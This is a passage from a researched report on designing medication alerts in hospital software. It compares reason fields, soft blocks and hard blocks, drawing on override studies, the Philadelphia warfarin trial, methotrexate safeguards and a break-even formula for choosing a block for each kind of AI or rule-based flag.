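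Clinicians chose reasons such as "defer to pharmacist" or "defer to primary physician" in tens of thousands of overrides, but the software didn't necessarily notify the pharmacist or physician. They could also answer that they would stop the other drug, an option that existed because some systems didn't let them stop it from the alert screen. In those systems, they had to override the alert and then remember to stop the drug.

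### Designing the reason field

Replacing free text with a menu can help. *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts* (Russ, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation in which 20 prescribers used both. They gave more clinically appropriate reasons with the menu and rated it as more efficient. But a menu supplies the wording, so a better-sounding reason may not reflect better thinking. Three prescribers also misread the new screen and thought they couldn't override the alert, which would have made a soft block act as a hard one.

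Wright and colleagues recommend a short list of reasons specific to each interaction, with an optional typed comment. They also want clinicians to be able to order tests and change drugs directly from the alert. No trial has compared a list built this way with a poor one, but the warfarin case shows why such a list should work better.

Suppose the software flags the discharge summary and offers these options, all taken from real lists: "Will monitor", "Benefit outweighs risk", "Patient tolerated before", "Defer to primary physician" and "Patient is NOT pregnant". A careful doctor who has booked a blood test will choose "Will monitor", but a careless one will probably choose it too, and the summary will go out with no test booked. "Patient tolerated before" might mean that the man has tolerated warfarin for years, which doesn't show that he can tolerate the combination. "Defer to primary physician"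 leaves the problem with a family doctor who may not know about it.

A better list for the same flag might look like this:

| Option | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Keep both drugs and test INR on day three | Opens an order for the test, asks for the warfarin dose, and adds both to the summary |
| INR test already booked | Looks for the booking and shows its date, or warns that there isn't one |
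| Warfarin stopped for good | Shows the discharge medication list so that the doctor can remove warfarin |
| Patient doesn't take warfarin | Opens the medication list for correction and reports the flag as a possible error |
| Other reason | Opens a text box and sends the text to the ward pharmacist |

Each of the first four options can be checked against the record. The first also requires a doctor who would otherwise have clicked "Will monitor" to complete the order for the test. Since the patient is going home, the order also needs to name a clinic or practice that has agreed to do the test and act on the result, because without that agreement it is only a more detailed promise.

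The software shouldn't preselect an option, because a hurried doctor would leave it selected. If the doctor gives no reason, the record should show that, as it did in the antibiotic pilot. The text box lets the doctor explain a situation that the designer didn't foresee. Without it, if the software rejected any of the first four options that didn't match the record, the doctor could no longer sign the summary as it stood, and the soft block would have become a hard one. The screen should warn doctors not to enter private information, since Wright and colleagues knew from earlier work that free-text reasons often contained patients' health information and sometimes passwords.

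AI flags make it harder to prepare such a list. A rule-based alert about warfarin always concerns the same kind of problem, but a language model may flag a combination or an omission that nobody anticipated. A hospital could write specific lists for its most common severe flags and use a text box for the rest. It could also have the model draft the options for each flag, but the model might then supply a plausible excuse the doctor would not have thought of. It would be safer to have the model suggest actions, such as booking a test, and leave the doctor to explain any decision not to take them.

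### When a required reason wastes time

The main objection to requiring a reason is that it produces meaningless text and takes clinicians' time away from patients. The Veterans Affairs records support the first point, and the number of ordinary alerts supports the second. If each of the two million reasons that Wright and colleagues collected took five seconds, clinicians spent about 2,800 hours on them.

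Requiring a written reason takes much less time overall when the flag is rare. At the imaginary hospital with 95% specificity, the software flags 585 of 10,000 summaries. Even at 20 seconds each, clinicians would spend a little over three hours in total writing reasons. With so few flags, the quality of the reasons is a bigger concern than the time.

Doctors are likely to enter meaningless text when most flags are wrong, because they repeatedly have to explain problems that don't exist. They are also likely to do so when the list leaves out the true reason, or when they know that nobody will read the answer. The Leuven hospitals avoided the last problem because pharmacists there reviewed thousands of the typed reasons and contacted the physician about the few that worried them. So reasons can have some value even when most alerts are irrelevant, as long as somebody has time to follow them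 up.

A hospital that can't provide someone to read the reasons, and can't link the options to actions, would do better to ask only for an acknowledgement. If a doctor clicks "Will monitor" without thinking, a pharmacist may believe that someone has arranged a blood test, whereas an unthinking click on "Seen" just leaves an uninformative record.

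## Hard blocks: what they prevent and what they delay

Even a well-designed list of reasons leaves the decision with one person, who may be rushed or mistaken. Hard blocks are meant to avoid this. The best evidence on their benefits and harms comes from a randomised trial in Philadelphia of a nearly hard block on ordering warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the drug pair in the warfarin case. The block stopped many of these orders, but the trial ended early because some patients went without drugs they needed. Like the other studies of hard blocks described below, the trial tested rule-based alerts, not AI flags.

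### The Philadelphia trial

Between August 2006 and February 2007, Brian Strom and his colleagues, who also ran the painkiller trial, randomly divided 1,981 clinicians at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals into two groups. Nearly all were residents, doctors still in specialist training.

According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the block appeared when a clinician ordered one of the drugs for a patient already on the other, or ordered both at once. The clinician saw a pop-up message that the system could not process the order because of a significant interaction. To proceed, the clinician could enter on the order that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems. The clinician could also phone the pharmacist and bypass the ordering system.

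The trial's name for this was a "nearly hard stop". A clinician could enter the *Pneumocystis* reason without a pharmacist, so it was a soft block for those patients. For everyone else, it was a hard block that a pharmacist had to release. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, describes the process for getting past the block as deliberately inconvenient.

In the control group, a pharmacist phoned any clinician who ordered both drugs, as was the hospitals' usual practice. The trial therefore compared a hard block that required doctors to call the pharmacist with a call from the pharmacist, not with a soft block.

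| | Nearly hard block | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Warfarin reordered | 78 | 121 |
| Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole reordered | 5 | 2 |
| Both reordered | 0 | 5 |

After adjustment, the odds that a clinician reordered the drug were 88% lower with the block (95% confidence interval 67% to 96%). Clinicians with the block still reordered the drug within ten minutes of 83 of the 194 alerts, so a determined clinician could often get past the block quickly.

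In 78 of those 83 cases, the reordered drug was warfarin. Hospital doctors often order warfarin one day at a time, after seeing the latest INR. If a patient was meant to be on both drugs, each day's warfarin order could therefore trigger the block again, long after someone had decided that the combination was acceptable.

### What the ten-minute measure shows

The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician went ten minutes without reordering the drug that had triggered the alert. This measures the immediate effect on the order. The difference between the groups is far too large to be due to chance.

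It is a weaker guide to what patients received. A doctor could have reordered the drug an hour later, or a colleague could have on the next shift. The doctor might also have obtained it by phoning the pharmacist, without reordering it on screen. For comparison, a study described earlier counted an identical prescription within the next 48 hours as an override.

The short window may also have favoured the block over usual practice. If a pharmacist phoned a doctor in the control group half an hour after the order and persuaded them to change it, the change came too late to count. The true difference in the share of patients who took both drugs was probably smaller than 44 percentage points, but these figures don't show how much smaller.

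The measure also counts every abandoned order as a success. If a patient urgently needed the antibiotic and the doctor was called away before phoning the pharmacist, the outcome still counted as a "desired" response. The 111 successes probably include some patients whose treatment was delayed.

### Four delayed treatments

Four patients in the group with the block had important delays in treatment, two with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole and two with warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days (International Business Times, *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*). Strom thought the clinicians had probably been distracted partway through prescribing and never made the call. According to the trial report, warfarin was stopped inadvertently in the two warfarin cases.

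Alerts were also rare, with about one for every five clinicians in that group over the six months. Most clinicians who encountered the block were probably seeing it for the first time, which may have made it easier to leave the task unfinished.

Penn Medicine reports that none of the four patients came to harm. But David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, who wrote an editorial on the trial, was especially concerned about the antibiotic delays. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is the best drug for some serious infections, and he judged that going without it had put these patients at greater risk than the interaction would have. That wouldn't be true of every patient, since another antibiotic might treat the urinary infection in the warfarin case just as well. The rule's only allowance for this difference was its exemption for *Pneumocystis*.

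The hospitals found the delays because their ethics board had insisted on monitoring. The board first refused to approve the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that withholding it from the control group would be unethical. It later agreed on the condition that the trial would stop if patients were being harmed, and it ended the trial less than a month before the planned finish because of problems in the group with the block. If the hospitals had only switched on the block and watched the ordering log, they would have seen a large fall in orders for a dangerous combination and probably kept the block.

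AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) records that they abandoned the block and relied on pharmacists' calls instead. About 300 patients a year there still received both drugs, sometimes for a good reason such as HIV.

The trial shows that a hard block can cause an order to be missed if the doctor has to remember to complete it elsewhere. Strom suggested that a simpler process might reduce this risk. The trial doesn't show that the block did more harm than good overall, because four delays are too few for a reliable rate and the ten-minute measure doesn't show how many bleeds the block prevented.

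### Hard blocks in other studies

A 2018 systematic review by Powers and colleagues covered 32 articles on hard stops. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports that care delivery improved in 11 of the 15 studies that measured it, and that half of the studies of patients' health found a benefit. Some studies reported fewer blood clots in trauma patients, fewer allergic reactions to drugs, better detection of ankle fractures and fewer unnecessary scans for back pain.

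TechTarget also gives overall success rates of 79% for process measures and 88% for outcomes. These rates don't match the counts (11 of 15 is 73%), so the exact proportions are doubtful, but most of the studies were clearly favourable.

Only four studies compared hard stops directly with soft ones, and hard stops did better in three. In one of those three, a hard stop on duplicate laboratory tests saved significantly more money than a soft one. The fourth study tested reminders to renew orders for physically restraining a patient. Both types of stop improved on having no alert, but they did not differ in how many orders clinicians renewed or how quickly.

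None of the four studies compared rates of adverse events. This is the review's most important gap for a designer choosing a block for a dangerous prescription. A mistaken hard stop on a duplicate blood test does little harm because the first result is already in the record, but one on an antibiotic can leave an infection untreated.

The category also included studies of fields that a clinician had to complete before moving on, which may be only soft blocks that require a justification. Not all of the review's results are therefore relevant to whether a pharmacist should have to release an order.

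Many evaluations of alerts compare the months before a change with the months after, when staff, patients or other policies may also have changed. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, the 2025 review cited earlier for its override range, includes 69 studies of prescribing alerts. Of these, 56 were not randomised, and only 12 of those 56 accounted for seasonal changes. Prescribing improved in 50 of the 56 non-randomised studies (89%), but in only 8 of the 13 randomised trials (62%). Weaker designs may have exaggerated the benefit, although the two groups of studies also tested different alerts.

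### What later research adds

The 2025 review doesn't give separate results for hard and soft blocks, so it can't update the comparison by Powers and colleagues. It covers research up to September 2023, with a few later additions. Eleven of its studies reported patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit, which gives more reason to believe that alerts can help patients as well as change what clinicians order.

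One of the seven, a Dutch randomised trial published in the *Lancet* in 2024, tested interaction alerts tailored to intensive care. Patients received fewer high-risk drug combinations and spent less time in intensive care. The trial tested tailoring the alerts rather than making them harder to pass, so it suggests that a hospital can gain a good deal by improving which alerts appear before it considers a stronger block.

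The study that comes closest to testing hard blocks on doses found that prescribing errors fell in a children's intensive care unit after it introduced dose checks with both hard and soft stops. The researchers compared periods before and after the change without accounting for seasonal differences. Because the unit used both kinds of stop, it is also difficult to separate their effects.

Another study in the review had a result similar to Philadelphia's. A hospital introduced an alert to shorten preventive antibiotic courses in heart surgery. The alert changed prescribing as intended, but surgical infections then rose. The researchers said that infections stayed within acceptable limits.

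### Grading alerts by severity

A hospital can limit these harms by keeping hard blocks for a few interactions. *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno, 2006) describes this approach at Partners HealthCare, the Boston network that included Brigham and Women's Hospital and Massachusetts General Hospital.

Brigham and Women's began showing interaction alerts in 1996. Every one interrupted the prescriber, who could override any of them by typing a reason. In 2001, Partners introduced a version that sorted the same list of interactions into three levels. Paterno counted a year of alerts from 2004 to 2005 at 31 of the network's primary-care practices:

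| Level | What the clinician must do | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop one of the two drugs | 73 (0.4%) |
| 2 | Stop one of the drugs or give a reason for keeping both | 3,770 (22.7%) |
| 3 | Nothing; the warning appears on the prescribing screen | 12,760 (76.9%) |

Level 1 was for life-threatening drug combinations that nobody should ever take. The most common included sildenafil (Viagra) with nitrates for chest pain. The button to continue stayed inactive until the clinician agreed to stop the existing drug. These blocks occurred about once a year for every 21 of the 1,510 clinicians in the study.

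Partners, in Boston, put warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole in level 2, a soft block with a justification, although the same pair got a nearly hard block in Philadelphia. Clinicians dropped one of the drugs after 110 of 260 alerts (42%). Some of those who kept both said there was no reasonable alternative. The 42% isn't directly comparable with Philadelphia's 57.2%, because the Boston patients weren't in hospital and the studies measured responses differently. Still, the Boston result is a reason to doubt that only a hard block can change this prescription.

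*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared 71,350 inpatient alerts at two academic medical centres that used the same checking service. Paterno's earlier plan for the comparison identifies the hospital with three severity levels as Massachusetts General. Brigham and Women's, where the list had originated, was still using the old system for its inpatients.

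At the hospital with severity levels, clinicians accepted all of the most severe alerts because the software gave them no other option. At the other hospital, where clinicians could override these alerts, they accepted 34% and overrode the rest. Paterno and colleagues did not report how many of those overrides were appropriate.

Clinicians accepted 29% of moderately severe alerts at the hospital with levels and 10% at the other. Clinicians at both hospitals could override these alerts, so a hard block can't directly explain the difference. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a presentation slide with nearly the same figures, suggests that clinicians had less alert fatigue because fewer alerts interrupted them. This is plausible because the new system had moved most drug interactions to a notice that needed no response.

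But the hospitals were not randomly assigned to their systems, and they had different staff and patients. Prescribers at Brigham and Women's also had to type their reasons, while those using the newer system could either type them or choose from a list. The comparison is stronger evidence for removing minor interruptions than for adding hard blocks.

### Methotrexate, isotretinoin and infusion pumps

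The best-established use of a hard block is for methotrexate tablets. People with rheumatoid arthritis or psoriasis take methotrexate once a week, and taking the same dose daily can kill them. Some cancer treatments involve daily doses. PSQH's *Call to Action* describes a patient who died less than a month after starting to take methotrexate daily, as the label directed, apparently because of a mix-up with another drug.

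The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American patient-safety organisation, has advised hospitals on this error since 2014. In its 2024–2025 edition, ISMP called for ordering software to default to a weekly dose, with a hard stop on every daily order to verify that the patient has a suitable cancer diagnosis. The 2026 edition, *Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Hospitals*, still lists accidental daily dosing as a safety issue.

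Methotrexate suits a hard block because a daily order for someone without cancer is almost certainly a mistake, the correction is obvious, and a pharmacist can check the exception against the diagnosis. Waiting a few hours for the order is also unlikely to matter for a patient who takes the drug weekly. None of these reasons applies to trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole in a patient with a serious infection.

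PSQH describes the safeguard as verification by a pharmacist, which would be a release. If prescribers can continue by choosing "leukaemia" from a menu, one who has confused the doses might click through the block.

A block on the doctor's order also can't catch a later error, such as a pharmacy dispensing the wrong tablets. The American Pharmacists Association's *Targeted medication safety best practices for community pharmacy* reports advice to add a stop at the till that holds the sale until a pharmacist steps in to review the prescription with the patient or a relative. In the case PSQH describes, the patient had no questions and so received no counselling. A stop at the till would have given a pharmacist a chance to notice that he had the wrong drug.

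Strom's example of a suitable hard block was one that stops clinicians from prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. Severe acne is unpleasant, but a clinician can delay or change its treatment, whereas the harm to the baby would be permanent. Strom told Reuters Health that hospitals should use hard blocks extremely judiciously.

Many infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate, have dose error-reduction software that stores limits for each drug. A nurse who enters a dose beyond a soft limit can confirm it and continue, but if the dose is beyond a hard limit, the pump won't start until the nurse changes it. Hard limits are useful against slips such as typing 100 instead of 10, because no patient should need the higher dose and the nurse can correct it in seconds. A hard limit set too low would block the dose for a patient who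 needs an unusually high one, so it has to be set well above normal doses.

In its 2026–2027 advice, ISMP recommends these pumps for injections that are impractical to give by hand at the right speed, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *15 hospital best practices for medication safety*. The software protects patients only when the nurse selects the drug from the library. Many pumps have a basic mode in which the nurse enters only a rate and volume, and the drug's limits don't apply.

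### How hard blocks fail

The Philadelphia patients' cases show how a delay can begin with an interruption of a few minutes. A nurse on a ward may notice a missing dose, but after discharge there may be nobody to notice it. If a hard block holds up the summary in the warfarin case, the man might wait for hours or go home without the antibiotic, and his family doctor might not receive the summary in time to arrange a blood test.

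Clinicians can also avoid the blocked route. Powers and colleagues describe a hard stop that required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a note template. Documentation did not increase, and users said they avoided the template because of the hard stop. Avoiding a safety flag could be more dangerous. The doctor in the warfarin case could delete trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole from the summary, sign it, and prescribe the drug separately on paper. The patient would then be worse off than if the software had let the doctor sign with a single click, because he would still take both drugs but no one reading the summary would see the combination.

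Clinicians can also get past a hard block by entering false information. In one study in the 2018 review, researchers suspected that users had entered incorrect values to stay below the threshold for a hard stop. In another, physicians had to complete a pain assessment, and many took the fastest route through it even when this made the record inaccurate or contradictory. Clinicians could have abused the *Pneumocystis* exemption in Philadelphia in the same way, though there is no evidence that anyone did. A false entry can do harm long after the order, because the next doctor or an AI system checking the record may treat it as true.

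Rewording the text may be enough to clear an AI flag, as it could be at Penda. A clinician might clear the warfarin flag by deleting the sentence about the anticoagulation clinic, and the block would then have made the summary less accurate.

A release also requires someone to be available to give it. At night, one pharmacist may be covering a whole hospital, or the pharmacy may be closed. Requests then wait, or pass to a senior doctor who is busy with another patient. If nearly every request turns out to be harmless, a tired pharmacist may also start approving them without opening the record, much as doctors click past familiar alerts. The hard block would then still cause delays but provide little protection.

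Clinicians sometimes accept hard blocks. Of the ten studies in the 2018 review that reported users' experiences, three found poor acceptance. Where acceptance was better, researchers credited involving users in the design, revising the block several times and responding quickly to complaints. In one study, the researchers thought clinicians had accepted the hard blocks because they seldom appeared.

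## Choosing the block for each kind of flag

A hard block that works well for daily methotrexate orders could leave an infection untreated if a hospital used it for an antibiotic. The hospital therefore has to choose a block separately for each kind of flag. It can settle most cases by answering six questions in order.

1. How severe is the harm if the doctor wrongly proceeds, and can anyone reverse it? A rash usually fades after the patient stops the drug, but a bleed into the brain can do permanent damage. If the harm is mild, a passive notice is enough.
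2. How often is the flag right? What matters here is the share of flags after which the plan should change, which is usually lower than the share that state a true fact. If nobody has measured it, the hospital should run the system in shadow mode first.
3. Is there ever a legitimate reason to proceed? If there is, the block needs a way through.
4. What does delay cost the patient? A few hours' wait for a weekly tablet costs almost nothing, but the same wait for an antibiotic in sepsis can be fatal.
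5. Will a later check catch the error before it does harm? This is likelier on a ward than after discharge.
6. Can someone release the block at any hour? If not, doctors have no way through at night.

Hospitals may overestimate how well they can meet the sixth condition. The *ASHP national survey of pharmacy practice in hospital settings* found that 92.5% of American hospitals had a way for pharmacists to review orders on demand in 2020. But fewer than one in five of the hospitals surveyed replied, and "on demand" could mean a wait of two minutes or two hours. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Clinical pharmacy services grow, but hospitals struggle to fill key roles*, nearly 88% of hospitals in the 2024 survey reported shortages of experienced pharmacy technicians.

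A flag should not have a hard block if the harm is mild or if there is nobody to release the block. The other answers have to be weighed against each other, which is easier with numbers.

### The break-even rule

For one kind of flag, *p* is the share of flags where proceeding is wrong. *H* is the average harm of a wrong order that goes through, and *L* is the average harm of delaying a right one, measured in the same units. Each block stops a share *a* of the wrong orders and delays a share *d* of the right ones.

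Replacing a soft block with a hard one prevents some harm and causes some. Per flag, the harm prevented is p × (a_hard − a_soft) × H, and the harm caused is (1 − p) × (d_hard − d_soft) × L. The hard block is better if the first exceeds the second, which rearranges to:

p/(1 − p) > (d_hard − d_soft)L ÷ [(a_hard − a_soft)H]

The left side is the odds that a flag is right. If 20% of flags are right, the odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25.

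Doctors already use this kind of reasoning for treatment. *The threshold model revisited* describes a model by Pauker and Kassirer for finding the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. The doctor should treat if the probability is higher than that.

As an invented example, suppose a hard block stops 90% of wrong orders and delays 30% of right ones, while a soft block stops 20% and delays 2%. The right side of the formula is then 0.28 ÷ 0.7, or 0.4, multiplied by L/H. If delaying a right order does a fifth as much harm as letting a wrong one through, the break-even odds are 0.08, and the hard block is better once more than about 7% of flags are right. If the two harms are equal, that threshold is about 29%. The rough estimate for the Leuven hospitals was 15%, so with these inputs the choice there would depend on how harmful delaying a right order was compared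 with letting a wrong one through.

Few clinicians could state L/H directly, but a hospital can work it out from their answer to another question. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, but not if it were lower. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. A hospital could ask its doctors and pharmacists what share of flagged orders would have to be wrong before they would hold up all of them. If they answered one in five, they would be treating a wrong order as four times as harmful as a delayed correct one.

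Their answer will be too high or too low if they think only of the worst cases. H is an average over all wrong orders, most of which may do no harm. In the intensive-care study described earlier, there were about 16 or 17 actual or potential injuries for every 100 inappropriate overrides. Similarly, L includes the many delays that nobody notices as well as the few that matter.

The table shows how the break-even share changes when one invented input changes and the rest stay the same.

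| Change | L is a fifth of H | L equals H | L is five times H |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 29% | 67% |
| Fast releases: the hard block delays 10% of right orders | 2% | 10% | 36% |
| Slow releases: it delays 60% | 14% | 45% | 81% |
| Careless releases: it stops 60% of wrong orders | 12% | 41% | 78% |
| Better soft block: it stops 60% of wrong orders | 16% | 48% | 82% |
| A later check prevents three-quarters of the harm under either block | 24% | 62% | 89% |

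A hard block is much easier to justify when pharmacists can release it quickly, so a hospital that wants one should first find out how fast its pharmacists answer at night. The case for a hard block is weaker if a better soft block or a reliable later check is available.

### Reviewers' time and clinicians' attention

The formula leaves out the people who handle the flags. Let K be the extra cost per flag of their time and attention, in the same units as H and L. The hard block is then better when:

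p > [(d_hard − d_soft)L + K] ÷ [(a_hard − a_soft)H + (d_hard − d_soft)L]

Suppose each release takes a pharmacist ten minutes, and the hospital would spend 50 hours of pharmacists' time to prevent one average wrong order from going through. K is then 1/300 of H. If L is a fifth of H, the break-even share rises only from 7% to 8%. If the hospital would spend only two hours, the share rises to 18%. Reviewers' time therefore matters most for flags about modest harms.

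Savings estimates can easily leave out someone's time. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a hospital that made doctors phone the laboratory to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests. Doctors made the call after 3% of the alerts, and the hospital avoided $183,586 in costs over two years. That figure accounted for the laboratory staff's time but not the time doctors spent on calls. The 3% also doesn't measure how many of the abandoned tests the patients needed.

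The burden on clinicians' attention is harder to measure. Hard and soft blocks both interrupt the doctor, so much of this burden is the same for either, although a hard block also interrupts a pharmacist who may be checking another patient's drugs. The burden matters more when deciding whether to interrupt at all. The New York study found that clinicians accepted fewer reminders as the number per visit rose, but it can't show how much burden one rare, severe flag adds.

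As an invented example, suppose that a passive notice stops 5% of wrong orders and delays no orders, and that each interruption distracts the doctor from other flags, which does 1% as much harm as an average wrong order. If L equals H, a passive notice is best when fewer than 18% of flags are right, a soft block is best between 18% and 29%, and a hard block is best above 29%. If L is a fifth of H, a soft block is never best, and the best choice changes from a passive notice to a hard block at about 8%. The soft block in this example stops so few wrong orders that it is hardly worth the interruption.

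These results depend on rough inputs. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, a simple threshold method may be enough when its result is clear, while an unclear result may require a fuller analysis of benefits, harms and costs. If 60% of flags are right and the break-even share is 7%, the hospital doesn't need better inputs. If the figures are 15% and 12%, it would do better to improve the flag or the soft block than to refine the estimates.

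### Why the Philadelphia figures don't fit the formula

In the Philadelphia trial, clinicians didn't reorder the drug after 57% of hard-block alerts and 13.5% of soft-block alerts, but these figures aren't estimates of a_hard and a_soft. The parameter a is the share of *wrong* orders that a block stops, and the trial didn't establish which orders were wrong. If half of them were, the hard block could have stopped 90% of wrong orders and 24% of right ones, or it could have stopped 57% of both and so not distinguished between them.

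Nor is the control figure a_soft, since pharmacists phoned those clinicians, and the ten-minute limit makes both figures unreliable.

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, a 2011 brief by Strom and Schinnar, gives further reasons for caution. The 194 alerts came from only 55 clinicians and involved 52 patients, so many were repeats and the effective sample was smaller than 194. The block worked best in its first three months and then steadily less well, although it was still more effective than the phone calls when the trial ended.

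The wording of the alert may also have distorted the count. When a doctor ordered warfarin for a patient already on the antibiotic, the alert displayed an instruction to stop the antibiotic, after which the warfarin order would go through. If the doctor did so and then had to re-enter the warfarin order, the trial would have counted a correct response as a failure. This could explain some of the 78 warfarin reorders.

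For similar reasons, we can't estimate d from the four delayed treatments. Four of 52 patients is about 8%, but nobody knows how many of the 52 needed both drugs, and the researchers looked only for certain kinds of delay.

*Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) gives a better picture of how pharmacists release blocks in ordinary use, though again for rule-based alerts. It covers a year of alerts at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan about drug pairs that the package inserts prohibit or advise against. To proceed, a doctor had to phone a pharmacist for a password, which changed daily, and give a reason.

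After the researchers removed repeats, 170 alerts remained. Doctors cancelled 59 of the orders (35%) and obtained the password for the other 111. If every cancelled order was wrong and every released one was right, p was 35%, enough to justify a hard block with the invented inputs even if L equals H. But the cancellation rate varied widely between drug pairs. Doctors cancelled 8 of 43 orders for a statin with a fibrate, two kinds of cholesterol drug, and 10 of 17 for albumin tannate, a diarrhoea medicine, with an iron supplement. Nasuhara and colleagues class the second pair as low-risk, so the alert that changed the most orders may have prevented little harm.

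The records showed no incidents from the 111 released orders, but with a sample of that size, the true rate of recorded incidents could still be nearly 3%. Nearly all the doctors chose "others" as their reason, so even a compulsory phone call didn't produce a useful record of why they went ahead.

### Designs between soft and hard

When a pharmacist reviews justifications afterwards, the doctor can give a reason and sign at once. The pharmacist then checks the flag, the reason and the record. The Leuven hospitals reviewed overrides this way. The pharmacist may do as much work as under a hard block, but the patient doesn't have to wait.

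Suppose the soft block stops 20% of wrong orders, as before, and the later review catches 70% of the rest in time. Together they stop 76% of wrong orders and still delay only 2% of right ones. A hard block that stops 90% would then be worthwhile only if at least 29% of flags were right when L is a fifth of H, or 67% when L equals H. Without the review, those thresholds were 7% and 29%.

This design works only if the pharmacist acts before the harm occurs. A bleed from taking warfarin with an antibiotic usually takes days to develop, so a review within a few hours is soon enough if someone can still reach the patient. A severe allergic reaction can begin within minutes, so the same review could come too late. The pharmacist also needs to see the clinician's reason for overriding the flag, but Wright and colleagues found that override reasons often weren't visible to other users.

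Other designs reduce the delay instead. The software could hold only the disputed drug and let the rest of the discharge summary go to the family doctor. It could allow the first dose of an antibiotic and require a release for the rest of the course, so that treatment starts while the pharmacist checks. A hard block could also become a soft one if nobody answers within, say, 20 minutes. This limits the delay for the patient, but a doctor could avoid the pharmacist by waiting, so the hospital would need to count how often the time runs out.

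A clinician's release should also cover repeats of the same alert. At Hokkaido, the system logged 1,449 alerts before the researchers removed repeats, more than eight for each of the 170 they analysed. Nasuhara and colleagues suggest temporarily switching off an alert that the same doctor has already overridden for the same patient and drugs. That would also have helped with Philadelphia's daily warfarin orders. The alert should come back if something relevant changes, such as the patient's kidney function.

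### Four flags

| Flag | Harm of a wrong order | Legitimate reason to proceed | Harm of delay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily methotrexate for arthritis | Can be fatal | None | Very low | Hard block, with release |
| Warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | Serious bleed, usually days later | Often | Moderate | Justification, then pharmacist review before the patient leaves |
| Known severe allergy, emergency, no alternative | Possibly fatal within minutes | Yes | Possibly fatal at once | Acknowledgement, with the reason recorded afterwards |
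| Contraindication that an AI model inferred from an old note | Unknown until someone checks | Often, because the flag may be wrong | Varies | A question about the note, which the doctor can answer alone |

**Daily methotrexate.** If delaying a correct order does a hundredth as much harm as letting a wrong one through, the break-even share with the invented inputs is 0.4%, or one correct flag in 250. Nearly all of these flags should be correct, so the result hardly depends on the inputs. Changing the order to a weekly dose should clear the block immediately.

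A pharmacist should still be able to release the blocked order, because the record may be wrong. A patient with both leukaemia and arthritis, for example, might have only arthritis on the coded list. The pharmacist should get the diagnosis from the record or the prescriber's clinic. Guidance for community pharmacies from NABP, the American association of state pharmacy boards, also describes a hard stop as the ideal for daily orders.

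**Warfarin with the antibiotic.** Strom told Penn Medicine that this interaction was "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter". But doctors can often manage it, so it is a poor candidate for a hard block. The designer can raise the share of correct flags by showing the flag only when the draft lacks a booked INR test. Checking for this may need AI, since the plan could be in the narrative.

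The doctor should then have to choose one of the specific options described earlier, such as booking the test, and a pharmacist should review the choice before the patient leaves. If no pharmacist works on the ward that evening, one could review the choice the next morning and phone the patient. A hard block becomes reasonable if reviewers find that doctors still send many patients home without a test, and if booking the test is enough to clear the block.

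**Allergy flag in an emergency.** Suppose a patient on heparin is bleeding heavily. The usual antidote, protamine, once gave her a severe allergic reaction, but the team has nothing else that will work in time. They may decide to give protamine anyway, with adrenaline ready. If delay is five times as harmful as a wrong order, the break-even share is 67% with the invented inputs. In an emergency with no alternative, far fewer of these flags will call for a change of plan.

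The software can't reliably detect when no alternative exists, so the doctor needs to be able to override any allergy flag in an emergency. The override should take one click, display the past reaction, and alert a senior colleague without waiting for a reply. The doctor can record the reason once the patient is stable.

Outside emergencies, a severe allergy may justify a hard block, but only if the flag is specific. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) analysed 101,492 rule-based allergy alerts at an Alabama hospital in 2023. The prescribed drug was the one on the patient's allergy list in only 9.7% of alerts. In 52%, the patient had already received the drug after the allergy was recorded. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of all alerts, and 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening.

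The researchers suggest that the hospital might safely suppress more than half of these alerts, though receiving a drug doesn't prove that the patient tolerated it. They also accept that clinicians may have overridden the alerts out of habit. In the Saudi study of medication alerts, reviewers judged 39 of 74 overridden allergy alerts appropriate, a lower share than for any other type of alert. A hard block on every allergy alert would therefore be intolerable, but it could be worth testing one that applies only when the ordered drug exactly matches one that previously caused the patient anaphylaxis.

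Suppose a pre-operative note from nine years ago contains the words "?ASA reaction, see chart". An AI model infers an aspirin allergy and flags a new aspirin prescription for a man who has just had a stent put into a heart artery. As *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models* (2026) points out, "ASA" can mean aspirin or the American Society of Anesthesiologists' scale of fitness for surgery. Once software settles on the wrong meaning, every later check can be consistent with it and still be wrong about the patient. Missing a negation, such as the "denies" in "denies use of metformin", causes the same problem.

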